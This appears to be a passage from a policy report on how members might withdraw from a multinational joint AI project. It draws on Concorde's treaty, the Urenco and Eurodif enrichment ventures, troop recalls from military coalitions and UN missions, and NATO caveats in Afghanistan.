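In all these cases, who left depended on budgets and politics, and the exit clauses mostly determined how much warning the others got. The exception is Concorde, where a member seems to have stayed because of the law.

### Concorde, a treaty with no break clause

On 29 November 1962, Britain and France agreed to develop and produce a supersonic airliner and to share the work, spending and proceeds equally. The treaty's seven short articles set no limit on costs, name no court and give neither government a right to withdraw. The British Cabinet had an estimate of £150–170 million for the development cost.

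Owen (2002) gives the fullest account of how the Concorde commitment came about, in *Concorde*, the record of a 1998 seminar at which former ministers, officials and engineers compared memories. The commitment grew quickly during drafting. In July 1962 the text covered only feasibility studies, which the Treasury limited to £50,000. By early November it was an agreement to design an aircraft, and by the end of that month to design and produce one.

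Nobody at the seminar knew of a document explaining why the treaty had no break clause, but the witnesses gave several reasons. Christopher Benjamin, who had been private secretary to successive aviation ministers, once asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister behind most of the preparatory work, who replied that you could not start something so large with the French assuming you were going to stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the omission was deliberate because the French usually backed out. Peter Jay, who chaired the session, had heard that Julian Amery, one of the British signatories, boasted of making the treaty impossible for any later government to escape, though Benjamin thought Amery was claiming too much credit.

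Aubrey Jones, who had suggested a joint aircraft to the French in 1959, was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it might find a project shared with another country harder to cancel. This explanation is compatible with the others, though all of them were recalled more than thirty years later and some are second-hand. A minister could have wanted to stop the French, the Treasury and his own successors from abandoning the project.

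Britain turned out to be the partner that wanted to leave the Concorde project. By June 1964, a briefing note to the prime minister put the cost at £275 million or more (The National Archives, *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde*, 1964). Labour won the October election, inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit, and within ten days announced that it wished to "re-examine urgently" the project. Ministers then found that the agreement was a full international treaty, not a commercial contract (Johnman and Lynch, *A Treaty too Far*, 2002).

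Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, told the House of Commons in November that the agreement did not provide for any indemnities if it ended (Hansard, 1964). He was right about the text, but Britain could still be liable under general international law. As Jenkins recalled in Owen's record, the government's law officers firmly advised that Britain would lose if France sued at the International Court in The Hague, and might have to pay about £200 million. The precedents Denza had researched pointed to full compensation for France's losses, so Britain could end up paying half the bill for an entirely French aircraft.

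In January 1965 Jenkins put the cost of continuing at £140 million or more for British taxpayers, according to Hansard (1965). On those figures, leaving would cost about £60 million more than staying. Neither figure was firm, and staying eventually cost several times the estimate. Still, Johnman and Lynch confirm that the comparison was part of the argument at the time. Jenkins also worried about the indignity of losing in court, and expected opponents to bring up the wasted £200 million in every later dispute over spending. On 20 January he told the Commons that Britain would stand by its treaty obligations.

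It is unclear whether France would have sued, or would have won. Handel Davies, a British official close to his French counterparts, was sure they meant to sue at The Hague. Jenkins later heard high-level hints, which he could not verify, that the French note of January 1965 was a last attempt and that Paris would have accepted cancellation if London had held out. M. J. Michell, who joined the British side in 1969, gathered many years later that the French ministry's own lawyers had expected to lose. If he was right, the treaty held because British and French lawyers each expected their own side to lose. Jenkins also believed that Britain could have ended the project by consent if it had approached the French confidentially, since they had private doubts too.

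British ministers kept looking for a way out of Concorde, and Sir Philip Jones, a senior official on the project, remembered them reviewing cancellation every three to six months. Their lawyers thought they could leave safely only if both governments agreed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* (Kossoff, 1999) describes Cabinet papers showing that ministers privately wanted to abandon the aircraft in 1968. That year Benn, the technology minister, got his French counterpart to accept terms defining a fundamental change. The government would not ask for more than that. Hansard's *Anglo-French Concorde Agreement* records that the minister answered only "No" when a member of parliament proposed amending the treaty to allow withdrawal on three months' notice.

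By early 1974 a joint committee of officials had concluded that the market for Concorde had almost disappeared, and that this was the fundamental change that made withdrawal possible. In July Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing met and agreed, in about fifteen minutes by one official's account, to finish sixteen aircraft.

That decision likely had causes besides the treaty. French opinion was overwhelmingly against cancellation, British trade unions were pressing Benn hard, and Britain had only recently joined the European Community. Hansard (1974) also records that £405 million of the £535 million development cost had already been spent. (This was probably the British half, since a former cost estimator at the seminar gave a total of £1.1 billion.) Cancelling in 1974 would have saved only a quarter of the development cost, whereas cancelling in 1964 would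 have saved nearly all of it, so the legal barrier to leaving mattered most in the early years.

The whole programme cost more than £1.7 billion, ten times the 1962 estimate, although inflation accounts for part of the difference. British taxpayers paid about £880 million. Only British Airways and Air France bought new Concordes, and the governments later wrote off what the airlines owed for them.

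Concorde is the clearest case of a technology project that held together because neither partner could withdraw freely, but it is a limited guide to AI projects. It had only two partners, so a British withdrawal would have left France to finish alone or stop, and France's losses would have been easy to count. The British government also assumed it would obey the International Court. In an AI project with nine members, the others could absorb a departing member's work and resell or reuse some of the chips, so the damages might be small. Leaked secrets might do enormous harm, but a court would find it hard to put a price on that harm.

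Being unable to withdraw from Concorde also caused problems. Michell blamed Concorde for Britain's departure in 1969 from the Airbus programme, which became far more successful and which the government took ten years to rejoin. Britain also remained a reluctant partner in Concorde despite the treaty. Benjamin wondered whether the constant reviews had delayed Concorde until airlines had already chosen the Boeing 747, and Jenkins thought that British reluctance had sent much of the work to France. In 1973 a parliamentary committee criticised the decision to commit to the project in a single stage, without break points at which Britain could have withdrawn.

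### Sharing enrichment without sharing the secrets

Sharing knowledge posed little danger to Concorde's partners. It is riskier for governments that enrich uranium together, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Two European enrichment ventures of the 1970s addressed this risk by limiting what each partner could take away.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together, and Urenco became their joint company. The three governments supervise it through a joint committee, where each can veto transfers of the technology. The United States and France later wanted similar plants, and further treaties in 1992 and 2005 set the conditions. Their plants received the centrifuges as "black boxes", which the operators run without access to the design. The French company Areva also bought half of the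 firm that makes the machines, on terms meant to keep Areva from learning the design.

These controls restrained governments better than they restrained individuals. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor in the centrifuge programme in 1972. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and lists of suppliers, built up the country's enrichment programme, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan was never a member of the venture, so no exit clause could have prevented this.

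Eurodif gave the countries that invested in it a share of the enriched uranium from its plant at Tricastin, but kept the enrichment technology in France. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and the following year Iran took over its 10% stake through a holding company with France. The stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the uranium. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant.

After the 1979 revolution Iran stopped its payments, and France later refused its request for uranium. The two countries settled the dispute in 1991. France repaid the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all, and Iran kept its indirect shareholding without any right to uranium. For France, the design had worked, since a partner that had become hostile left with money and no enrichment technology. A middle power might conclude that a joint AI project offering it access to a model but no copy of the weights would leave it similarly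 reliant on the host's goodwill.

### The same terms at the pace of AI

If a joint AI project took effect on 1 January 2027 under the space station's terms, a member that regretted joining could leave a year later. Under CERN's terms, it could first give notice in January 2034 and would leave at the end of 2035. Under ITER's terms, it could not leave until the end of 2038.

A member would find it hard to know what it was promising over such a period. A government that made a ten-year commitment in December 2016 would have done so before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues use, the cost of a leading training run would rise nearly sixfold during a two-year notice period, and from $500 million to about $3 trillion over ten years. Growth will surely slow before then, but no finance ministry could sensibly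 estimate its country's share of the cost.

A ten-year ban on withdrawal would also do little to guarantee the supply of chips. Those a member contributed in 2027 would be obsolete well before 2037, so the member would have to keep buying new ones, and its legislature could decline to pay for them, as Congress did with ITER. If the project had chosen the wrong technical approach, the ban would also keep members in a failing project, like Concorde, while others built a more successful one, like Airbus.

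One year's notice is long by the standards of AI in 2026, when leading companies release new models every few months. A project could complete four 90-day training runs in that time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would keep its lead for half that long if it paused. CERN's accountants want a long notice period so that they can plan the budget, but in an AI project it would give a departing member's staff another year to read the newest research before they went home to compete with the project.

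The drafters could require a departing member to keep paying and to let the project use its chips for the full year of notice, but end its access to new research and new weights on the day it gives notice. The member would need something in return, perhaps continued use of the models that existed on that day. Otherwise, it would have a strong reason to copy what it wanted before giving notice.

CERN's programme rule looks like a better model for the length of the commitment than ITER's ten years. Members could commit to one data centre and its first two years of training runs, with a ceiling on the cost and a break point before the next stage. ITER's rule on construction would carry over well, since a member that leaves should finish paying for a building that the others would not have started without that member. Canada's duty on the space station would also carry over well. A member that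 supplied an essential part of the computing system would have to leave it in working order, and the project would pay for what it kept.

None of these terms addresses the main difference between AI and particle physics, which is that a member leaving an AI project could carry the weights of a frontier model home on a few disks. CERN's Convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so a departing member knows almost nothing that outsiders cannot look up. The most valuable thing it helped to pay for, a ring of magnets 27 kilometres round, stays underground in France and Switzerland. ITER's members also undertook to share their results widely and to use what they receive only for peaceful purposes.

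The motive for leaving would also be different. Spain, Yugoslavia and the United States Congress wanted to save money, and an exit charge is a reasonable deterrent to leaving for that reason. A government that left an AI project because it expected to build something decisive on its own would willingly pay the charge. Urenco and Eurodif are more useful precedents for that case because they limited what each partner held. France could end its dispute with Iran by repaying a loan, but the Dutch had no settlement to offer after Khan took centrifuge drawings to Pakistan.

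## How often governments bring their troops home early

Notice periods and exit charges apply only to formal withdrawal. Governments can also recall what they have lent, as they have done most visibly with soldiers. A state that sends a battalion to a coalition keeps full command over it, so it can legally and physically take its troops back at any time. The UN has no standing army, so its missions also rely on troops lent by member states, as Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman note in *Only as fast as its troop contributors*.

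Governments can recall troops quickly. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero won Spain's election in March 2004 after promising to leave Iraq, and he brought home the country's 1,300 soldiers in less than two months. A state leaving CERN has to wait at least a year. Because little stops a government from recalling its troops, the record of early recalls shows how often states take back their share of a joint effort simply because they want to.

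### Forty-three coalitions, 1946 to 2001

Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2015) provide the broadest count in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001*. They started with 199 interventions that involved more than 1,000 soldiers and aimed at combat or intimidation. In 43 of these, troops from two or more countries fought together. They excluded each coalition's lead state and any contributions below a minimum size, which left 143 contributions by 62 countries.

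A contributor counted as a defector if it disagreed with the lead state and then pulled out, or changed what its troops were doing, before the lead state did. Exits that the lead state ordered or welcomed did not count. Of the 143 contributions, 19 (13%) ended in defection. Sixteen of these were ordinary withdrawals. In two others the government stopped fighting, and in the last the government turned on its ally.

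The other 124 contributors, or 87%, stayed until the lead state ended or changed the operation. Since 19 defections can have affected at most 19 coalitions, at least 24 of the 43 coalitions lost no members early. Most governments therefore kept their word, even though staying endangered their soldiers and they could have simply ordered them home.

Pilster and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a new leader makes withdrawal more likely. They expected so because a new leader may hold different beliefs about when force is useful, may judge the mission's progress more objectively than the person who chose it, and owes less to the supporters and allies who backed the original decision. Leaders changed during 33 of the 143 contributions, and a change raised the risk of withdrawal by about 10 percentage points on average.

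Countries that change leaders may differ in other ways from those that don't, so Pilster and colleagues paired each of the 33 contributions that had a change of leader with a similar one that didn't. This gave an estimated effect of between 11 and 28 points. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because only seven of the 33 pairs had one country defect while the other stayed, and the most detailed model used 14 variables to explain 19 defections.

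One of the seven pairs was Australia and South Korea in the Vietnam War. Both fought beside the United States for more than six years. South Korea had one leader throughout, Park Chung-hee, and kept 37,000 soldiers in Vietnam until the Americans stopped fighting in 1973. Australia had several prime ministers, all from the same party. One of them, John Gorton, doubted the policy of fighting communism far from home and announced a gradual withdrawal in December 1969. Australia's last combat troops stopped fighting in November 1971.

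The comparison fits the theory but does not prove it. The United States had begun withdrawing its own troops in mid-1969, so Gorton was following the lead state as well as his own beliefs. South Korea also earned much more from the war than Australia did, through American payments and business in South Vietnam.

Democracies were somewhat less likely to defect than other states, but holding an election during the operation raised their risk. For a typical democracy, the estimated chance of defection rose from 0.8% to 2.5% if it held an election, and to 5.1% if it also changed its leader. These figures are well below the overall rate of 13% because the missions with the highest defection rates were unusual. Contributors were much more likely to abandon missions that took no side between a government and its opponents, and missions that intervened in another country's domestic dispute.

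### Who left Iraq

The American-led coalition in Iraq lasted from the invasion of March 2003 until its UN mandate ended in December 2008. Tago (2009), in *When Are Democratic Friends Unreliable*, followed 37 partner states month by month and found that 16 withdrew unilaterally. Using a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor speeds up or delays an event, he found that national elections sped up withdrawal, but a change of leader after an election did not predict it. He argues that a leader whose challenger opposes the war brings the troops home to avoid losing votes.

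Patrick Mello disagrees with Tago about elections and with Pilster and colleagues about new leaders. *Paths towards Coalition Defection*, his study, covers 51 leaders of 29 democracies that sent troops to Iraq. Eighteen of the leaders announced a full withdrawal well before the mandate ended. The other 33 kept their troops there while they were in office, or withdrew only as the whole operation was closing.

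Mello used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions associated with an outcome, rather than estimating the average effect of each condition as a regression does. He gave every leader a score between 0 and 1 on five conditions: taking over after the troops had gone in, facing an election soon, leading a left-wing government, having sent few troops relative to the defence budget, and having lost soldiers or civilians in Iraq. Gordon Brown, for example, scored 0.6 as a new leader because he took over from a party colleague without an election.

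Four combinations, which overlap, accounted for 16 of the 18 withdrawals:

- a new leader from the left;
- a leader whose country had suffered deaths in Iraq;
- a conservative leader who had sent the troops in the first place;
- a leader who had sent the troops, but only a small contingent.

All four combinations also required that no election be due within two months. Every leader who fitted one of them withdrew, but Mello derived the combinations from the same 51 cases and has not tested them on another war.

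The evidence from Iraq supports Mello's view of new leaders. Of the 22 leaders who inherited a deployment, eight (36%) withdrew the troops. The other ten withdrawals came from the 29 leaders who had sent the troops, which is almost the same rate (34%). A new leader mattered when the government also moved to the left, as in Spain, Italy and Australia.

Iraq may have been an unusual war. Even in the countries that took part, an average of 62% of the public opposed it, so the leaders who had joined it also had good reason to withdraw. Japan's Junichiro Koizumi and Denmark's Anders Fogh Rasmussen both sent troops and later announced that the troops would leave. In a less unpopular operation, the original leader would have less to gain from withdrawing, and the difference that Pilster and colleagues found could reappear.

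Mello's case against the election effect is weaker. He points out that 31 leaders faced an election while their troops were in Iraq, but only two announced a withdrawal in the two months before one. However, he counted leaders who kept their troops there as facing an election if one took place at almost any point in their time in office, but counted leaders who withdrew them only if one took place within two months after the announcement. If elections come every four years, we would expect one in 24 announcements to fall in that window by chance, which is fewer than one of the 18, but two did.

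These numbers show that most announcements did not come near an election, but not that elections discourage withdrawal. Both authors could be partly right, since Mello dates the announcement and Tago the exit. A government that announced its decision in mid-term and brought its troops home before the election would fit both accounts.

The share of leaders who announced an early exit also understates the effect on the coalition, because a country that had several leaders had several chances to leave. The 18 leaders came from 18 different countries, so 62% of the democracies in Mello's study had a government that announced an early exit. However, Romania's defence council overruled its prime minister, and Australia and Denmark left some supporting units behind.

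| Contributors | Period | Early exits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 contributions to 43 coalitions, without lead states | 1946–2001 | 19 | 13% |
| 37 partner states in Iraq | 2003–2006 | 16 | 43% |
| 29 democracies in Iraq | 2003–2008 | 18 announced | 62% |

The rows use different definitions, so they are only roughly comparable. The Iraq counts, for example, include contingents as small as New Zealand's 60 army engineers. Still, the Iraq coalition clearly lost far more of its members than the typical coalition since 1945. In a dissertation on such defections, Cantir concludes that commitments to ad hoc coalitions are fragile in the long run because they depend so much on domestic politics.

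Some governments kept their troops in Iraq through political changes at home. Poland did so under several prime ministers and a new governing party. South Korea increased its deployment until it was the third-largest, after those of the United States and Britain.

### Deaths among peacekeepers

Nine of the 18 withdrawals from Iraq fitted the combination of factors that includes deaths. Latvia's government decided to leave after an attack killed two of its soldiers in December 2006 and both the opposition and members of the governing coalition called for withdrawal. The Philippines left after insurgents kidnapped a Filipino contractor and threatened to behead him.

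Evidence is mixed on whether deaths lead countries to send fewer peacekeepers to UN missions. Levin (2021), in *Peacekeeper Fatalities and Force Commitments to UN Operations*, found that countries generally reduced their contributions after losing peacekeepers between 1990 and 2011, and that wealthy countries made larger cuts than poor ones. There was less evidence that democracies were more sensitive to deaths than other states. Raes, Du Bois and Buts (2019), in *Supplying UN Peacekeepers*, studied members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, from 1996 to 2014. They found that only deaths from illness led countries to send fewer people, and found no effect from total deaths or deaths in attacks.

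These results are hard to reconcile, because the countries that should have reacted most strongly on Levin's account hardly reacted to attacks in the other study. This may be partly because countries join for different reasons. Across 41 UN operations between 1990 and 2015, states were more willing to keep their troops in place after deaths if they were next door to the conflict or received foreign aid in return for sending troops, both of which gave them something to lose by leaving.

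Melin and Kathman (2023) argue in *Sticking it out* that violence in the host country drives contributors to withdraw from peacekeeping missions. On their account, countries are more likely to pull out when the mission needs them most, so a contingent that has stayed through five quiet years may still leave when violence rises. They also argue that democracies hold out longer than other states, because peacekeeping serves their voters' interests and a UN mission gives their politicians political cover.

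### Egypt, Rwanda and Sierra Leone

In May 1967, a UN force of 3,378 people from seven countries was stationed between Egypt and Israel. It had kept the border fairly quiet for ten years. On the evening of 16 May, Egypt's chief of staff told the force's commander to remove his observation posts, and over the next two days Egyptian soldiers took over several of them. Egypt's formal request for the whole force to leave reached UN Secretary-General U Thant at noon on 18 May, and he agreed that evening.

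U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, argued that the force had entered Egypt by consent and could stay only as long as the consent lasted (United Nations, 1967). Two of the seven contributing countries had also quickly told him that they would take their troops home, and he expected others to do the same if the UN resisted Egypt's demand that the force leave. The first troops left on 29 May. When war broke out on 5 June, Canada's contingent had gone but nearly all the others were still there, and the fighting killed 15 peacekeepers.

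Egypt hosted the force but contributed no troops, so it had none to recall. The comparable event in a joint AI project would be a host state ordering foreign staff out of the data centre. Egypt's legal commitment was also weaker than it had sounded. In 1956 Dag Hammarskjöld, U Thant's predecessor, asked Egypt to promise not to withdraw its consent until the force had finished its task. Egypt refused, but agreed to declare that it would act "in good faith". The United Nations report concluded that the declaration did not limit Egypt's right to end the mission.

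An Israeli delegate warned in November 1956 that Egypt could prepare for war behind the UN force and then dismiss it. But Israel refused to let the force operate on its side of the border, so the mission depended on Egypt alone to host it. With a second site in Israel, the UN could have kept some observers in place, though probably too few to prevent a war.

Belgium's exit from Rwanda weakened the UN mission by more than Belgium's share of the troops. In April 1994 Belgium supplied about 440 of the mission's roughly 2,500 troops, and they were among the best equipped. On 7 April, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian paratroopers who had been protecting the prime minister. Belgium decided within days to leave and urged other governments to end the whole mission. Its troops were gone by 20 April, and most of Bangladesh's contingent left too.

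Belgium withdrew less than a fifth of the UN force in Rwanda in 1994, and the mission lost most of the rest within weeks. On 21 April the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. A few hundred peacekeepers, many of them Ghanaian, stayed and protected thousands of people, while the genocide killed at least half a million. In May the Council authorised 5,500 troops, but governments took months to supply them.

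The UN mission in Sierra Leone survived a larger withdrawal. India had about 3,000 troops there and Jordan about 1,800, together well over a third of the force. In September 2000, a memo leaked in which the mission's Indian commander accused senior Nigerian colleagues of colluding with the rebels over diamonds, which they denied. India announced its withdrawal that month. Jordan followed in October, complaining that Western countries would not contribute troops to the mission. Both contingents had left by the end of February 2001.

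Other countries replaced them. Pakistan and Bangladesh sent thousands of soldiers, and by early 2002 the force was larger than before they left, at about 17,000. By then the mission had finished disarming the fighters. India and Jordan had given the UN months to find substitutes, compared with the days Belgium gave it. British troops had also intervened in Sierra Leone in May 2000, so the mission had help against the rebels.

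Departures also spread from one country to others in Somalia and Iraq. After losing 18 soldiers in a battle in October 1993, the United States announced that it would leave Somalia, and other Western countries then left too, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In Iraq, Honduras, which served in a Spanish-led brigade, announced its exit as soon as Spain did, and the Dominican Republic did the same within days. When a larger partner leaves, a small contributor loses practical support and can leave with less embarrassment.

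UN peacekeeping has shrunk since then. Campbell and Cunningham report that it had 52,486 personnel in 2025, about 48% fewer than in 2016. They attribute much of the decline to divisions in the Security Council, which has stopped authorising new missions, so most of it did not come from governments recalling their troops. But they also find host governments increasingly willing to withdraw their consent, as Egypt did. Members can withhold money as well as troops. According to ISS Africa, many states do not pay their share of the $5.6 billion peacekeeping budget, and the United States owes the most.

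### The chance of losing at least one member

Even when each member is unlikely to defect, the chance that at least one will can be high. Forethought's plan has the United States and eight other founders. If each of the eight decides independently and has the same chance of defecting as the contributors in the 43 coalitions, 19 in 143, then each has a 124/143, or about 87%, chance of staying. The chance that all eight stay is (124/143)<sup>8</sup>, or about 32%, so the chance of at least one defection is about 68%.

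On the same assumptions, one of the eight members would leave on average. The chance of exactly one defection is about 39%, and the chance of two or more is about 29%. A project that could carry on after losing any one member would therefore survive in about 71% of cases, while one that needed every member would survive in 32%.

But members are unlikely to decide independently. They all receive the same bad news, and one departure can set off others, as in Rwanda. If the average rate of departure stays the same, these links make it less likely that anyone leaves but more likely that several leave together. Suppose the eight founders formed two blocs of four, and the members of each bloc always stayed or left together. The chance that anyone leaves would fall from 68% to about 25%, but if either bloc left, the project would lose at least half of its junior partners.

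The 13% rate may also be wrong for AI. It is a rate per contribution, however long the contribution lasted. Military operations end, but an AI project could run for decades, which would give each member more time to leave. Pilster and colleagues did find that longer contributions were less likely to end in defection, but this is partly circular, since leaving early makes a contribution shorter.

The rate also excludes lead states, which Pilster and colleagues left out because a government that builds and commands a coalition has much stronger reasons to stay until the mission ends. That is sensible for their question, but the 68% therefore doesn't cover the member whose exit would do the most harm. If the United States left the Forethought project, it would take most of the compute with it.

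### Soldiers and chips

The clearest difference between a war and an AI project is that researchers in a data centre are not killed doing their work. Deaths contributed to many of the exits from Iraq and to Belgium's exit from Rwanda, and without them a government would face less sudden pressure to leave. This is a reason to expect a lower rate of recall than in the troop figures, and perhaps a much lower rate than in Iraq.

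Other shocks could push a government to leave a joint AI project, as casualties can in a war. A member might discover that a partner had used the joint model to spy on it, or an accident with the model might turn voters against the project. Costs could also rise faster than a parliament would accept. These shocks are all less certain than deaths in a war, and a government could usually take longer to respond to them.

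Governments in a joint AI project would change as often as those in the troop data, and over a long project nearly every democratic member would have a change of government. The figures from Pilster and colleagues imply a defection rate of roughly 11% for contributors that kept their leader and 21% for those that changed. At those rates, the chance of at least one defection would be about 85% if all eight founding states changed leaders, against about 60% if none did. Iraq suggests that the effect would be smaller if the original leaders also wanted to leave, or if the new ones broadly agreed with the project.

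A joint AI project would therefore be safest from withdrawal in countries where the main opposition party also supports it. The Iraq war was a partisan issue in Spain and Australia, and in both countries the opposition had promised withdrawal before it won. A new prime minister would have less reason to treat the AI project as a predecessor's mistake if their own party had helped to negotiate it.

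Replacing a lost contribution to a joint AI project would probably be harder than replacing the troops in Sierra Leone was, because dozens of countries have an infantry battalion to lend but few have thousands of spare AI chips. A project could absorb the loss more easily if it kept some capacity in reserve and required members to give the several months of warning that India and Jordan gave.

The rewards for staying and leaving also differ. Most members of a military coalition gain little directly from the operation besides the lead state's goodwill, while a member of a joint AI project would get a model that its companies and public services could use every day. That should be a stronger reason to stay than goodwill is. But researchers recalled from an AI project, unlike a battalion sent home, would take the project's main asset with them. Past troop withdrawals provide very little evidence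 about when a government would recall its people because the project was succeeding.

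## Staying in while limiting what one's contribution may do

A government that keeps full command of its troops can recall them, but it can also leave them in a coalition and still decide where they go and what they do. Most of the contributors that Pilster and colleagues counted stayed to the end, but their count did not measure how much commanders could use the soldiers who stayed. NATO's war in Afghanistan is the best record of this because the allies argued about it openly for years.

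### What counts as a caveat

NATO defines a caveat as any limit a nation places on forces or civilian staff available to the alliance that keeps NATO commanders from using them fully in line with the approved plan. In 2011, Germany withdrew its crews from NATO surveillance aircraft. If it had instead left them aboard with orders to keep away from Libya, that would have been a caveat.

Rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, are part of the plan and bind every contingent, so they are not caveats. A government creates a caveat when it opts out of a rule. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) describes how Germany added "Special Remarks" to NATO's rules in Afghanistan. The remarks prohibited lethal force unless an attack was under way or imminent, so German soldiers could not fire on fighters who had begun to retreat or reposition.

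A lack of capability is not a caveat either. A helicopter crew without night-vision equipment cannot fly safely in the dark, whatever its government allows. But governments sometimes send too little on purpose, which *NATO at War*, the opening chapter of Auerswald and Saideman's 2014 book, treats as a separate means of control. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the United States sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania but delayed their supporting units and never authorised the helicopters to fight.

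Governments normally tell the alliance about their written caveats. NATO staff have listed these in spreadsheets since at least the Bosnia mission of the 1990s, according to Auerswald and Saideman's 2009 conference paper *NATO at War*. Unwritten caveats may come to light only when a contingent declines a commander's order, and more than one senior commander called them "insidious". Officers also spoke of "soft caveats", where a unit holds back on its own initiative because it expects a political row at home.

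Each contingent also has an officer who holds its "red card" and can refuse an order. Some officers must telephone their capital before they act, which has the same effect as a ban if the answer comes too late. In early 2004, officials in Ottawa sometimes took 24 hours or more to reply to requests from Kabul. On a few occasions the Canadian general in charge there had to look for other troops while his government deliberated.

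### The record in Afghanistan

NATO led the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2014. The force began in Kabul and spread across the country in 2005 and 2006, and some governments that had signed up for peacekeeping ended up in a war.

Saideman and Auerswald put the number of known restrictions at between 50 and 80, based on remarks by two NATO generals, one in October 2006 and the other in June 2008. Nobody knows how many unwritten restrictions there were.

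The most important restrictions limited where troops could serve. Germany largely confined its troops to the fairly quiet north, and France kept its main battalion around Kabul. Some contingents could fight only in self-defence. At least one did not operate at night, and the Congressional Research Service's *The NATO Summit at Riga, 2006* adds that some governments restricted the use of certain equipment after dark. One ally apparently would not carry Afghans, even wounded ones, in its helicopters, and another country's troops could not serve beside those of a historical rival.

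Regional limits also affected the training of the Afghan army. German mentors lived and worked with Afghan battalions in the north, helping them plan and call in air support. When one of those battalions went to fight elsewhere, its mentors stayed behind.

The limits on helping other contingents nearly led to disaster in the spring of 2006, when rioters in the northwestern city of Meymana attacked a Norwegian base. The Norwegians called for help, but caveats kept nearby forces, mainly German, from leaving their own areas. Britain eventually sent a relief force from the other end of the country, in what an American general later described to Auerswald and Saideman as "a near thing."

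NATO's leaders discussed the problem in Riga that November. They agreed to remove some caveats and promised that every ally would help forces in an emergency, regardless of the caveats that remained. It is hard to tell how much this changed. In NATO's transcript (2006), Secretary General Jaap de Hoop Scheffer first said that 20,000 of ISAF's 32,000 troops were now "more useable", and a few minutes later said 26,000. NATO used the higher number in its summary (2006). Neither text defines "more useable".

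Commanders gave a much smaller figure. UPI (2006) reported that they could move an extra 2,500 troops around the country, about 8% of the force, because the Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia and Luxembourg had lifted caveats that kept their soldiers in supply roles. (Luxembourg had eight soldiers there in 2009.)

Accounts of what the larger members conceded differ. The Congressional Research Service recorded that France and Italy lifted their caveats, while the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Germany, France, Spain and Italy agreed to roll back some of theirs. Saideman and Auerswald still rated German, Italian and Spanish caveats as tight throughout the period to 2009.

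The promise of emergency help also had weaknesses. De Hoop Scheffer insisted that ISAF's commander alone would define an emergency, but conceded in the same answer that a national government might want the final decision over specific forces. Auerswald and Saideman (2009) point out that commanders could not plan operations around troops they could use only once something had gone wrong. German officials later maintained that NATO had never asked their troops to rescue an ally, but officials from allied countries disagreed.

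### What the restrictions cost

General John Craddock, NATO's top commander until 2009, thought that individual caveats seem reasonable at first but "start to sink the ship" as they accumulate (Atlantic Council, *In war-by-coalition, allies can be ‘first enemy’*, 2009). According to a columnist cited there, Craddock would gladly have given up extra troops if the allies had dropped their caveats.

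A delay could matter as much as a prohibition. After a large prison break in the summer of 2008, French mentors and their Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late because they needed permission from Paris. Canadian officers told Saideman and Auerswald that the delay significantly affected an important operation.

Caveats also shifted danger onto other countries. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers from a contingent of about 2,800, while Germany had lost 29 from one of about 4,200. Soldiers called the more restricted contingents "ration-consumers". Canada sent fewer troops than Germany but seems to have had more influence in ISAF, because its soldiers would do what the commander asked.

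It is uncertain how much of ISAF's trouble came from caveats, but they were not the only cause. ISAF was short of helicopters throughout, and a German unit with few armoured helicopters would have struggled to fight in the south even with permission. Dell Dailey, the US State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, therefore went too far in blaming caveats entirely. "It has got nothing to do with capabilities," he told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It Boils Down To Rules of Engagement*.

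### Why some governments restrict more than others

Saideman and Auerswald explain caveats first by who decides to send troops. In a coalition government, several parties must agree, and the least enthusiastic one can demand conditions, which become caveats. These tend to last because lifting them also takes several parties' consent. A president or the leader of a single-party government can decide alone, so the result depends on whether that person cares more about winning or about how the troops behave. Saideman and Auerswald trace that preference to earlier experience.

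They rated the 16 countries that had at least 500 troops in Afghanistan in December 2009. The table also lists average public support for the mission, mostly from polls between August 2006 and December 2008.

| Country | Government | Public support | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Coalition | No figure | Tight |
| Germany | Coalition | 38% | Tight |
| Italy | Coalition | 37% | Tight |
| Romania | President and premier | No figure | Tight |
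| Spain | Single party | 32% | Tight |
| Turkey | Coalition until 2002, then single party | 18% | Tight |
| Australia | Coalition until 2007, then single party | 47% | Medium |
| Netherlands | Coalition | 48% | Medium |
| Norway | Coalition | 49% | Medium |
| Sweden | Coalition | 43% | Medium |
| Canada | Minority | 41% | Medium, then loose |
| France | President and premier | 37% | Medium, then loose |
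| Denmark | Coalition | 48% | Loose |
| Poland | President and premier | 21% | Loose |
| United Kingdom | Single party | 35% | Loose |
| United States | President | 57% | Loose |

Germany fits the theory best. Its parliament, the Bundestag, must approve every deployment and renew it each year, so ministers drafted mandates that would win broad support. In April 2009, as fighting spread north, the defence minister removed restrictions on some offensive operations. The Bundestag's defence committee apparently did not find out about the change until July.

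In France, the president decides what French troops abroad may do. In Afghanistan, Jacques Chirac kept the main battalion in Kabul while a small special forces unit fought, almost unseen, near the Pakistani border. Nicolas Sarkozy, who took office in May 2007, wanted more influence in NATO and moved French troops into more dangerous areas, although the war was not becoming more popular in France.

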